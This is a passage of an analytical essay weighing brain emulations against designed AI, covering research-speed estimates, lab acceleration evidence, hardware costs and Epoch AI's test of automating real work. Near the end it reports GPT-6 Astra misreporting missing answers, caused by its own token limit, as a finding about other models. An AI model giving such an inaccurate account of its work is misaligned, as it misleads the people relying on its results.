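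Hanson's simplest reply is that this team would need too much hardware. A mind that runs a million times faster needs at least a million times the hardware, so the team would use at least as much as a trillion human-speed emulations. If the economy starts with enough hardware for a billion human-speed emulations and gives 1% of it to AI research, it would have to grow 100,000-fold to run the team, which takes about seventeen doublings. By Hanson's count, designed AI would have arrived after ten doublings.

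So the tenth of a second is impossible, but a smaller project is still possible. On the first day, 1% of the hardware would run 10 million researchers at human speed, 10,000 times as many as in Hanson's comparison.

He also thinks people overstate the differences between researchers. Some publish far more than others, but copies of those researchers assigned to different problems wouldn't all do equally well. This is plausible but makes little difference, because without the factor of 100 for talent, the three centuries would still take only ten seconds.

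Diminishing returns matter much more. Hanson argues that most innovation comes from outside formal research and that fields depend on one another's advances. Where people have measured it, the rate of progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers, so quadrupling the researchers only doubles the rate. He adds that if progress rose in proportion to research, countries that spend heavily on research should grow much faster, and they don't. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country can use discoveries made elsewhere.

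In general, multiplying research labour by k multiplies the pace of progress by k^λ, where economists call λ an elasticity. Proportional returns mean λ = 1, and Hanson's square root means λ = 0.5. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a current best guess that AI progress would be 1.75 times faster if researchers worked four times faster, which implies a λ of about 0.4.

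These values allow a second estimate of the era's length, based on research labour. Suppose AI research starts with the 10 million researchers from the example, and their number doubles every month along with the economy. With square-root returns, progress starts at 100 times today's pace and rises by 41% a month. The first month then brings about ten years of progress at today's pace.

| Returns to research labour | 150 years of AI progress remaining | 10 years remaining |
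|---|---|---|
| Proportional (λ = 1) | 5 days | 9 hours |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 6 months | 1 month |
| Redwood's estimate (λ = 0.4) | 9 months | 2 months |

With diminishing returns, the results are close to those of Hanson's doubling formula, although the two methods have little in common. The critics are right that the era would hardly exist if returns are proportional. Hanson's figure of a thousand researchers is too low for today's AI industry, and a larger figure makes the era longer. With 100,000 researchers, the square-root results rise to twelve months and five months.

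The weakest reply is that fast researchers would bring an *equal speed-up elsewhere*. Hanson says they could accelerate any field that physical processes don't strongly limit, so AI would gain only modestly on the rest of the economy. But he bases his monthly doubling time on a physical limit, how fast factories can reproduce themselves, while AI researchers mostly write software and run experiments on computers. If factories limit the economy more than they limit AI research, AI will advance faster than the economy, and *a* could be well above two. If every field did speed up equally, the economy would double faster, and the era would last the same number of doublings but fewer days.

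### Alexander's criticism of the evidence

In the book, Hanson supports his claim of diminishing returns with a 2011 study by Alston and colleagues. Alexander found that the study related crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research. It did not cover other fields or private research, which he said usually has much larger effects. He thought the study was far too little evidence for such a surprising claim about AI.

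Alexander also objected to Hanson's remark that a sudden explosion in machine intelligence sounds like a comic-book plot. He thought this was no stranger than a civilization that turns from humans to emulations within a year or two. A 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on the blog Bayesian Investor was friendlier, but its author listed the assumption that many subjective centuries would pass before designed AI among the book's most uncertain.

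In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he claims more expertise on what his scenario would be like than on how likely it is. He spent most of the reply on whether work-focused emulations would have lives worth valuing and did not defend the crop study. *Researcher Returns Diminish* makes a broader case than the book's citation, but it contains no measurements from AI research.

### Evidence from AI companies

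Such measurements now exist because AI companies have added a large amount of machine labour to their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index by which Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it was automated. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

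The index therefore relied on Claude to grade Claude, and it measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. In August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute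 does not explain it.

If 80% is right, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8 times. With Redwood's λ of 0.4, research labour would have to be more than four times as productive. Redwood's best guess, made about the earlier Mythos model, was only 1.55 times. Either Anthropic's researchers gained much more from AI by October than Redwood thought likely, or returns to research labour are higher than 0.4. The second possibility would shorten an emulation era considerably.

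METR may have seen evidence that would settle this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The public figures are also less clear than the headline suggests, because METR's estimate comes partly from benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer.

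Google's evidence points the other way. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although Google had automated some parts. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The October finding is more useful here because it concerns the speed of the whole research process.

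A company can automate a lot of work and gain little speed, as METR (2026) shows in a research note on coding. It models research output as

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β),

where q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of everything else that research needs, and β is the share of time researchers spend coding. If β is 0.3, ten times as much code doubles research output. If β is 0.1, it adds only 26%. The work that AI can't yet do holds back the rest.

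*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, discusses a related argument by the researcher Tom Cunningham that even autonomous AI researchers can run into diminishing returns as long as humans still contribute something the AIs can't. Many models that predict an explosion in AI progress assume that AI does all the research.

Emulations would meet that condition from the start. A copied researcher could do everything the original could, including choosing problems and judging results, so no part of the work would wait for slow biological humans. The modest gains at today's companies therefore probably understate what emulated researchers could do. Their main constraint would be computing power, because every experiment would use hardware that could otherwise run more researchers.

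### How much AI progress would remain

The formula applies only if emulations come first, which requires AI to remain unable to do most jobs until at least the late 2040s. Current forecasts are therefore a poor basis for setting R. Mowshowitz quotes one by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's figures and finds AI research plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. If Todd is right, the formula won't apply.

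How much remains in such a future depends on why AI stalled. If AI still lacked many abilities, R could be fifty years or more. If it lacked one or two ideas, the researchers who had just learned how brains compute would be the most likely to find them, and *a* would also be high. Byrnes's argument that nobody can emulate a brain without first understanding its learning algorithm makes the second case more likely.

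A reasonable range for R is five to fifty years. The era would then last from ten days to a little over three months if the economy doubled monthly, and from four months to a little over three years if it doubled yearly. In either case, the economy would grow by 26% at the low end and tenfold at the high end, compared with a thousandfold in Hanson's main case. Emulations would probably have little more wealth when they faced designed AI than when they took over, especially if competition kept their wages close to the cost of their hardware.

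A moratorium would make the length of the era depend on how long governments could enforce it. Ten years is a long time for an international agreement to hold, and emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those ten years as ten thousand.

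## Comparing what each kind of mind costs to run

An emulation era of weeks or months would leave emulations little time to save, so most of them would have to keep earning the cost of their hardware. Whether they could depends on how much an hour of their work costs compared with the same work from designed AI. For either kind of mind,

cost per hour of equivalent work = (N × p) ÷ (s × q).

*N* is the number of chips the mind runs on, *p* is the hourly rent per chip, and *s* is the mind's speed relative to a human. *q* is how much the mind gets done in an hour of subjective time, relative to the worker it would replace. A mind on 100 chips at $3 each costs $300 an hour. If it thinks four times as fast as a human but gets half as much done per subjective hour, the equivalent of one hour of human work costs $150. *q* has to be estimated separately and is harder to estimate than the other terms,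 but setting it to 1 for every mind lets us compare hardware costs alone.

### Free copies and falling wages

Copying either kind of mind costs almost nothing. An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of AI computing, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an emulation spread over thousands of H100s could load onto new ones in about two seconds if each had a 400-gigabit network link. Storing two petabytes of brain data at ordinary cloud prices costs about $40,000 a month. A designed model that runs on 16 chips takes up at most 1.3 terabytes and costs about $26 a month to store. Both kinds of mind can multiply as fast as chips can be found for them, so the cost of running them matters much more than the cost of copying them.

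Hanson's 1994 argument about falling wages depends on unrestricted copying. The supply of uploaded workers can grow as fast as factories build hardware and investors pay for it. A copy doesn't need savings, because if wages exceed the cost of living, an investor can lend it the price of its hardware and collect the debt from its earnings.

To put numbers on his example of the contract lawyer, suppose hardware costs $10 an hour, lawyers earn $200, and she needs another $5 an hour to find life worth living. Each copy initially earns $185 an hour more than it needs, so she and her investors keep making copies until the wage is close to $15. Only a conspiracy among the willing lawyers could keep wages up, and that would work only if there were very few of them.

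Hanson describes two points at which wages could stop falling. The first is the level at which no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making. The second is subsistence, where a lower standard of living would reduce a worker's productivity so much that the worker couldn't afford even that. He expects selection to push wages from the first point towards the second, because the uploads who accept the lowest wages make the most copies, and lenders prefer them.

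Some wages would stay higher for a while. Hanson expects the price of copies' work to include the cost of training the first upload in a new trade, as the price of software includes the cost of developing it. A family of copies might also agree to limit its numbers. Neither would keep wages higher once a rival family learned the same trade and charged less.

The argument assumes that the hardware to run an emulation costs less than the wage it would earn. If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run, nobody would copy a lawyer who earns $200 an hour, and biological lawyers wouldn't have to compete with her copies. The argument also applies to designed AI, which its developers can copy just as freely. Hanson accepted this in 1994, when he wrote that the upload era might end once human-level AI was available "at competitive hardware costs".

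### How much computing a brain needs

Published estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain differ by many orders of magnitude, mainly because they assume different levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels range from simplified networks of neurons to individual molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that the corresponding requirements range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Based on hardware trends in 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers to be able to run a network of spiking neurons in 2019, a model with detailed electrophysiology in 2033, and one that also tracked metabolites and neurotransmitters in 2044.

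Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this down with two specific models. In the simpler one, a neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires at a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks the currents through ion channels in each, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. The detailed model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Each synapse takes about 8 operations per step, or 80,000 per second, so 170 trillion synapses need about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. The neurons add only about 2%.

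Carlsmith (2020) gives a much lower number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, for which he consulted more than thirty experts. He thinks that, with the right software, 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed below 10%. He relies mostly on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do its tasks. He checks these by scaling up from parts of the visual system that artificial networks already approximate, and by using the brain's energy budget to set an upper limit.

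The two central figures differ by a factor of 14,000, and much of the difference comes from wasted arithmetic. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, but the detailed model updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. If neurons fired once a second and the computer did about 100 operations only when a spike reached a synapse, simulating the synapses would take only 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second, which is within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith finds plausible.

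The rest of the difference arises because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings, whereas Carlsmith's estimate is for software that only has to do the same tasks. Designed AI could be that software, so his figure is at least as relevant to the computing power designed AI might need as to what emulations might need.

| Source | What the figure describes | Operations per second |
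|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Software that does the brain's tasks by any method | 10^15 |
| LessWrong essay | A detailed emulation that learns and updates synapses only when spikes arrive | 6 × 10^17 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | A detailed emulation that cannot form lasting memories and updates every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulations at levels from coarse to molecular | 10^15 to 10^30 |

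People also use "one brain" as a unit of computing. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing capacity of civilizations, sets the unit at 10^16 and says its brain counts are accurate only to within a factor of ten. It also states that the unit does not imply that a computer of that capacity could run a person.

### From operations to dollars

The LessWrong essay converts the detailed model into hardware in four steps.

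1. *Add long-term learning.* This roughly doubles the arithmetic, to 3 × 10^19 operations per second, and brings the memory to about 5 petabytes.
2. *Update synapses only when spikes arrive, and use shorter numbers.* The arithmetic falls to about 6 × 10^17, which some 5,000 H100s could handle.
3. *Find room for every synapse.* A silent synapse needs no arithmetic but still takes up memory. About 3.5 petabytes remain, enough to fill more than 40,000 H100s.
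4. *Delete the weakest synapses.* Moderate pruning brings the total down to roughly 20,000 H100s.

The essay's full range is 10,000 to 40,000, so its central case already includes pruning. Nobody has tested pruning in a detailed brain simulation, and the cost doubles without it.

At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The essay estimates that the emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, so an hour of its subjective time would cost $40,000 at human speed and about $8,000 at top speed. The higher speed requires no extra chips, because the number of chips depends on how much memory the emulation needs, and at human speed their processors would be partly idle. Running more slowly would save no money, because the emulation would still need the same number of chips. An emulation short of money could cut its costs only by pausing completely and moving to cheap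 storage.

H100 chips now rent for more than $2 an hour. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By mid-October 2026, an index of transactions was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the emulation costs about $55,000 an hour, or $11,000 to $55,000 per subjective hour.

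Newer chips don't lower the cost yet. Nvidia's B200 has 2.4 times the memory of an H100, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists its rental price at $9.52 an hour in late November, about 3.5 times the October rental price of an H100. The same emulation would cost about $79,000 an hour on B200s.

Owning the hardware would be cheaper than renting it. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for one unpruned emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for such a machine, or about $14,000 an hour over five years of continuous use, before electricity and staff. Today's rents therefore include a large scarcity premium, but even without it emulations would be far too expensive for ordinary work. If the chips were free, electricity alone would still make emulations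 too expensive for such work at human speed. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them use 14 megawatts, which costs around $1,100 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

These figures could also be much too low. If simulating a synapse faithfully took a hundred stored variables instead of a handful, the brain would take up about 68 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of 850,000 H100s, and cost $2.3 million an hour to run. Existing simulations also perform far worse than the estimates. Fudan University's simplified model needed 14,000 chips to run at 1/120 of natural speed. If those chips had rented at the H100 price, simulating an hour of brain activity would have cost $4.6 million.

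### Matching a worker, then matching an AI

An experienced professional costs about $200 an hour. To match that, the cost of running an emulation would have to fall 274-fold at human speed, or 55-fold at five times human speed.

The history of supercomputers gives a rough idea of how long this might take. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of the leading Japanese machine of 2004 but only 540 times the memory. If memory per dollar improved at the same rate as memory per machine, a 55-fold fall in the price of memory would take about 13 years, and a 274-fold fall about 18.

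Designed AI is much harder for an emulation to match on cost. In the essay's example, a language model uses about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments it generates) to write a 2,000-word memo. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the range the essay gives for leading models, the memo costs 3 to 9 cents. If an emulation needs three subjective hours to write it, the memo costs $33,000 at the higher speed and $164,000 at human speed, or about 400,000 to 5 million times as much.

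This comparison understates the AI's cost, because serious work also requires reading, planning and failed drafts. But even if the AI used a thousand times as many tokens, its memo would cost $30 to $90, and the emulation would still cost hundreds or thousands of times as much.

The cost difference is now growing. The average price customers paid for AI models, weighted by use, fell 39% from October to November 2026 while chip rents rose, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Some of that fall may reflect customers switching to cheaper models. Emulations would pay the higher rents but wouldn't benefit from the cheaper models.

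Comparing hardware avoids the question of how AI companies set their prices. The essay assumes that one instance of a leading model occupies 8 to 16 H100s. At 16, the hardware for one instance rents for $44 an hour, and the emulation's 20,000 chips could run 1,250 instances instead. If future models needed 100 chips each, the same hardware could still run 200 instances. This comparison favors emulations because it treats each AI instance as no faster than a human, even though an instance can write a memo in minutes.

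### Why a thousandfold speed needs different machines

The machine described above couldn't come close to the speed of Hanson's typical emulation, even at unlimited expense per copy.

The chips have to advance the whole brain together, one step at a time. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds for each step. At five times human speed, they have 20, and solving the neurons' equations takes about 11 of these, leaving 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, the neurons' equations alone would take longer than the 10 microseconds available. Adding chips would give each one fewer neurons to update, but communication between chips would soon limit the speed. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross a computer network and return. At 1,000 times, a step lasts 0.1 microseconds, in which light travels only 30 metres.

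Placing simulated neurons carefully across chips could ease this somewhat. Signals take several milliseconds to travel between distant parts of a real brain, so chips that simulate distant regions don't need to exchange messages at every step. But neighbouring neurons need fast communication, which requires memory and processors packed tightly together.

Hanson's 1994 example assumes hardware of that kind. He supposed that a brain needs 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of memory, and imagined running it on nanomechanical computers, hypothetical machines that compute with moving parts of molecular size. His upload would have a body 7 millimetres tall, think 260 times as fast as a human and use 16 watts. Running at their top speed, 20,000 H100s would need about 45 million times as much energy per subjective hour. No physical law rules out large improvements over today's chips, but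 anyone who uses Hanson's speeds is also assuming a revolution in hardware, which would be available to designed AI too.

### What could make emulations cheaper

The $55,000 estimate already includes two of the usual suggestions for cutting costs, event-driven simulation and pruning. Event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, may also save less than hoped. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that detailed neurons are hard to simulate this way because they change continuously, and that tracking events takes a lot of computation in dense, active networks. More aggressive pruning might halve the cost again.

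*Specialised chips* have more room to improve. An emulation fills an H100's memory but leaves most of its processing power idle. A chip with several times as much memory for the same processing power could reduce the number needed from 20,000 to about 5,000. Neuromorphic chips go further by imitating the brain's layout and computing only when spikes arrive. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five of these systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but matching its synapses would take about 1,300.

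Networking would remain a substantial expense. In the talk *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (2023), Andregg of Eon Systems put the price of network equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. At that price, connecting 20,000 chips at 400 gigabits per second each would cost $80 million, or about $1,800 an hour spread over five years. Andregg was optimistic about the total, particularly if a circuit-level simulation is enough, and expected requirements to fall within five to ten years.

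*Distillation* is the only method here that might cut costs a thousandfold. Engineers would run the full emulation and train a smaller network to reproduce its behavior. If the smaller network needed only Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, and also needed less memory, it could run on about eight H100s for $22 an hour, far less than a human professional costs.

How well this works depends on the smaller network's training data. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers can train a replacement for each region on the spikes that enter and leave it, and the emulation produces enormous amounts of such data. If they can use only speech and behaviour, they get far less information per hour. Either way, it is much easier to capture someone's behaviour over the next few seconds than to capture how their memories and beliefs would change over ten years.

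Learning those slow changes might require running the teacher for years of subjective time. At five times human speed, each subjective year would cost $96 million, and ten would take two calendar years. Even ten years would be affordable if copies of the distilled mind then did a billion hours of work, since it would add only about a dollar an hour. The harder questions are whether the distilled mind would still behave like the person after years of new experience, whether it would still count as that person, and what the teacher would have to live through to produce the data.

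Distillation also works on designed AI, and AI companies already use it. An engineer who can replace brain regions with small networks can also keep only the regions useful for a job, which produces a cheaper competitor. Designed AI benefits from cheaper hardware as well. If chip rents fell tenfold, an emulation at its top speed would cost $1,100 per subjective hour instead of $11,000, and a 16-chip AI would cost $4.40 instead of $44. Emulations might then find work that biological humans do today, but they would still cost 250 times as much as the AI. Only savings specific to emulations, such as chips with the right balance of memory, would reduce that ratio.

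### Whether comparative advantage would save their jobs

A common reply is that emulations don't need to be cheaper than designed AI to find work. Economists have taught since the early nineteenth century that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The better producer has limited time, so it should specialise where its lead is greatest and buy the rest. By the same reasoning, designed AI would concentrate on science or engineering and leave emulations some work, such as drafting contracts.

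The reasoning holds for biological humans. If an AI can both prove theorems and draft contracts, it has to take time away from theorems to draft contracts. A human who drafts the contracts therefore saves someone the rent on an AI's chips, and the human's brain doesn't run on chips that the AI could use.

An emulation's does. Consider what the owner of 20,000 H100s can do with them for an hour, if competition among AI companies has brought the price of legal work down to the AI's running cost of $44 an hour:

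| What the chips run | Hours of legal work | Income |
|---|---|---|
| One emulation at five times human speed | 5 | about $220 |
| 1,250 instances of designed AI | 1,250 | about $55,000 |

Both kinds of mind are equally good lawyers here, and the emulation could sell all its work. But its owner would lose nearly $55,000 an hour by running it. The theory of trade assumes that a country can't turn its workers into the other country's workers, but a chip can switch from one kind of mind to the other in seconds.

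In a competitive market, an emulation can cover its costs only if N ÷ s, its chips divided by its speed, is no larger than the number of chips an equally good human-speed AI needs. In the example, N ÷ s is 4,000, while the AI needs 16 chips. The rent on chips doesn't affect this condition because it changes the cost of both minds in the same proportion. If demand for AI were satisfied, rents would fall towards the cost of making and powering chips, but the price of legal work would fall too.

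The economist Pascual Restrepo finds a similar limit for human workers in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where computers can do all valuable work. As computing grows, wages approach the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. A biological lawyer in the example could therefore still earn $44 an hour, which might be a decent living if AI made goods cheap. For each subjective hour, an emulation would earn the same $44 but owe $11,000 in rent.

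A few emulations could escape this condition by selling something that designed AI can't supply. If customers insist on a particular singer, negotiator or friend, that person's emulation can charge whatever they will pay. At today's rents it would need to earn at least $11,000 per subjective hour, which very few people earn now. Distilling the emulation to run on eight chips would lower that to $22 or less, and many more people might then find customers who wanted them in particular.

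A ban on designed AI would also change the calculation, because it would remove emulations' competitor for work and the largest bidder for chips. Emulations would still have to cost less than biological humans, and the world has few chips to run them on. A forecast used in the LessWrong essay puts the global stock at about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else.

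Everyone else would need subsidies or property. At $55,000 an hour, running an emulation continuously costs about $480 million a year, so it would need $9.6 billion invested at a 5% return. An emulation that ran for one day a year and spent the rest in storage would need about $36 million. At $22 an hour, less than $4 million would pay for continuous running.

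## Judging whether human mental software could hold its own on equal hardware

In the comparison of running costs, *q*, the amount a mind gets done per subjective hour, was set to 1 for every mind. Suppose engineers had closed the whole gap in hardware, so that an emulation and a designed AI of the same speed both cost $44 an hour. An employer would then choose between them on *q* alone. If the AI's *q* is 1 at every task, and the emulation's is 1.1 at negotiating contracts and 0.7 at checking them, work that costs $44 from the AI would cost $40 from the emulation for negotiating and $63 for checking. The employer would therefore use the emulation to negotiate contracts and the AI to check them.

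Nobody can measure an emulation's q yet. But an accurate emulation would work about as well as the person it copies, so tests that compare designed AI with people are a reasonable substitute.

### The usual reasons for expecting human minds to lose

Many people expect human minds to lose to other software even on equal hardware. *Can Human-Like Software Win?* (Hanson, 2017) lists their reasons. Other software could lack human biases, remember more reliably, scale up more easily and communicate more widely. Programmers could base it on formal theories of learning and decision, and could understand it better, which would make it easier to control and modify. It might also modify itself.

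Hanson replied that these reasons apply equally to the software people write now. A large old program is also hard to understand and risky to modify, and little of it rests on formal theory. He had polled his Twitter followers about a future in which all software resembled either human brains or the software people write now, and only a quarter expected the brain-like kind to lose badly. Most people who predicted that human minds would lose expected an entirely new kind of software to win.

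Nothing on the list explains why an unknown kind of software should beat the familiar kinds. The unknown kind would start with a handicap, because nobody would have spent decades improving it or adapting other systems to it. Hanson concluded that people simply believe the range of possible software is huge and that competition will eventually find something better. That belief is a reason to expect great change, but it counts equally against every present kind of software.

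Hanson's Twitter followers are a poor sample, but the argument doesn't rely on them, only on the assumption that the new kind of software hasn't arrived yet. Hanson counted trained software among the familiar kinds, but no program in 2017 could both draft a contract and prove a hard theorem. Today's large models are arguably the new kind of software his followers expected, so the usual reasons can now be checked against them.

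| Usual reason | Emulations compared with today's trained AI |
|---|---|
| Fewer biases | Little difference, since models learn from human writing and pick up many of its biases |
| Better memory | A modest advantage for AI, since both could look things up in a database |
| Easier scaling | A clear advantage for AI: developers can train a larger network, but a faithful emulation stays the size of a brain |
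| Wider communication | An advantage for AI, whose instances can take in one another's full working notes in seconds |
| Easier to understand | Little difference, since nobody can read either kind of network the way a programmer reads code |
| Easier to modify | An advantage for AI, which developers retrain routinely |
| Formal theory | Little difference, since AI developers found much of what works by trial and error |

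### Why software takes over the least tangled tasks first

Hanson makes a positive case for human minds in *A Tangled Task Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, starting from how tasks depend on one another. Two tasks are connected if the people doing them have to coordinate, and the more detail they have to coordinate, the stronger the connection. A task is *tangled* if it is in a densely connected part of the network of tasks. Connections to the outside world also count, so someone who works alone can have a tangled job.

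Reading a gauge every hour is barely tangled, while deciding whether to close the plant is very tangled, because the decision depends on customers, regulators and staff, who all then have to adjust to it. Hanson puts monitoring, estimating, operating machines and doing repairs at the less tangled end, and judging quality, planning, selling, resolving conflicts and training people at the more tangled end. The more tangled tasks tend to pay more.

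To automate a task, somebody has to write the software and adapt the tasks connected to it, so a task with few connections requires less adaptation. Before computers existed, people did every mental task, including those that needed only a small part of the brain's ability. Programmers automated these first. As hardware became cheaper, they moved on to tasks that use more of the brain and need more coordination.

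The tasks that remain are therefore the ones in which human minds are hardest to replace. Hanson sees two advantages that could let emulations and their descendants keep doing them:

- **Fit with institutions.** People have long been adapting languages, tools, firms and contracts to human minds.
- **Integration.** The size of the skull limited how many mental tools evolution could give us, but evolution had a very long time to find good ways of connecting them. Engineers have built substitutes for many of the tools without learning to combine them as well.

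Hanson adds that an organisation usually writes less integrated software than a single programmer does. He expects software that writes software to do even worse.

Integration matters most when the steps of a job depend on one another, because mistakes spread. Suppose a designed AI gets each step right 98% of the time and an emulation 99.5%. If the steps are separate, someone can redo the few that went wrong, so the difference hardly matters. If one mistake spoils the whole job, the AI completes a 20-step job correctly 67% of the time and the emulation 90%. At 100 steps, the figures are 13% and 61%, so the AI needs about 7.5 attempts per success and the emulation 1.7. On equal hardware, the emulation would easily win this work. If it cost 250 times as much to run, as in the last section's example, it would win only jobs with more than about 360 interdependent steps.

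This calculation is sensitive to the error rates. If the AI improved from 98% to 99%, the threshold would rise to about 1,100 steps, and at 99.5% the emulation would have no advantage at all. An AI that could catch its own mistakes every ten steps would also avoid having to start over. But the calculation leaves out the work of having someone check whether results are sound, which is greater for the mind that fails more often.

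A reader of Hanson's 2017 post pointed out that most jobs don't need a whole mind, however well integrated. An emulated programmer doesn't need sexual drives or a longing for glory at work, and someone on a help line would do better if they couldn't take offence. If processing power is scarce, employers will want to pay for as few mental circuits as possible. Another reader doubted that employers would cut the circuits for speech and higher thought, since firms rely on both.

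### Human minds as legacy software

Hanson argues that the human mind's Stone Age design need not lose to a newer one, since old designs often survive. Many banks still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, because so many other systems depend on them. Suppose one of these programs costs $10 million a year more to run than a modern replacement would, and switching would cost $200 million. At 10%, the interest on that $200 million would be $20 million a year, so the bank keeps the old program.

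The analogy holds where replacing a mind would force everyone around it to change. A manager who knows which promises the firm has made, and whom it must not offend, is like an undocumented program that a hundred other programs depend on. Hanson thinks minds in these positions could keep much of their human structure for a long time, even with new modules attached.

This argument is weaker if the replacement can take the same inputs and produce the same outputs, since the systems connected to it then hardly need to change. AI that writes software also makes switching cheaper. If the bank could switch for $50 million, the capital would cost only $5 million a year, and the bank would replace the old program.

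Hanson himself says that programmers make legacy systems more fragile as they adapt them, until someone has to start again. Emulations might have a similar problem. In 2016, Hanson wrote that he expected them to become less flexible after a subjective century or two of work. An owner could go back to a younger copy, but that copy would have to learn everything that had changed since.

### Designed AI in human institutions

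Fitting into human institutions would give emulations little protection against language models, which can also work in a world built for people because they learned from what people wrote. They use human languages, follow the conventions of a legal brief or a business plan, and increasingly operate software designed for people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's description of its 2026 model, lists tasks the model can do, including filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar and drafting summaries in the user's email. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still falls well short of a perfect score, but it can do office tasks without anyone having to redesign the office for it.

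Hanson predicted that the descendants of human minds might talk in a language recognisably derived from natural language and make agreements under something like contract law. Designed AI could now do both. Software companies have also begun building interfaces for AI agents, so some institutions are adapting to designed AI, the emulations' competitor.

The remaining advantage is mostly legal and personal. A contract needs parties that a court can hold to it, and some clients want to deal with a particular person they trust. An emulation would benefit only if courts and clients accepted it as that person. It might then keep a job that designed AI could do just as well, but because of its status rather than its mental software.

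### Epoch AI's test of real work

Integration is harder to test because most benchmarks consist of self-contained questions, where integration matters least. Epoch AI tried to test it on its own staff's work.

The project began with Anson Ho, a researcher who tried to hand his own tasks over to AI in February 2026. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. AI failed every task, including rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters.

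By October, Epoch had expanded this into 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

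In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when scored against the items Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. A model that reached 100% could take over the task. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met the easier items, so the 65% average doesn't mean AI was two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee.

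Some of the failures look like failures of integration. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. AI is fairly good at both setting up runs and analysing data, but Astra didn't connect the missing answers with the token limit it had set. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer drew a simple one.

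Basic chart-making, the one task that AI had already taken over, was also one of the least complicated. Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

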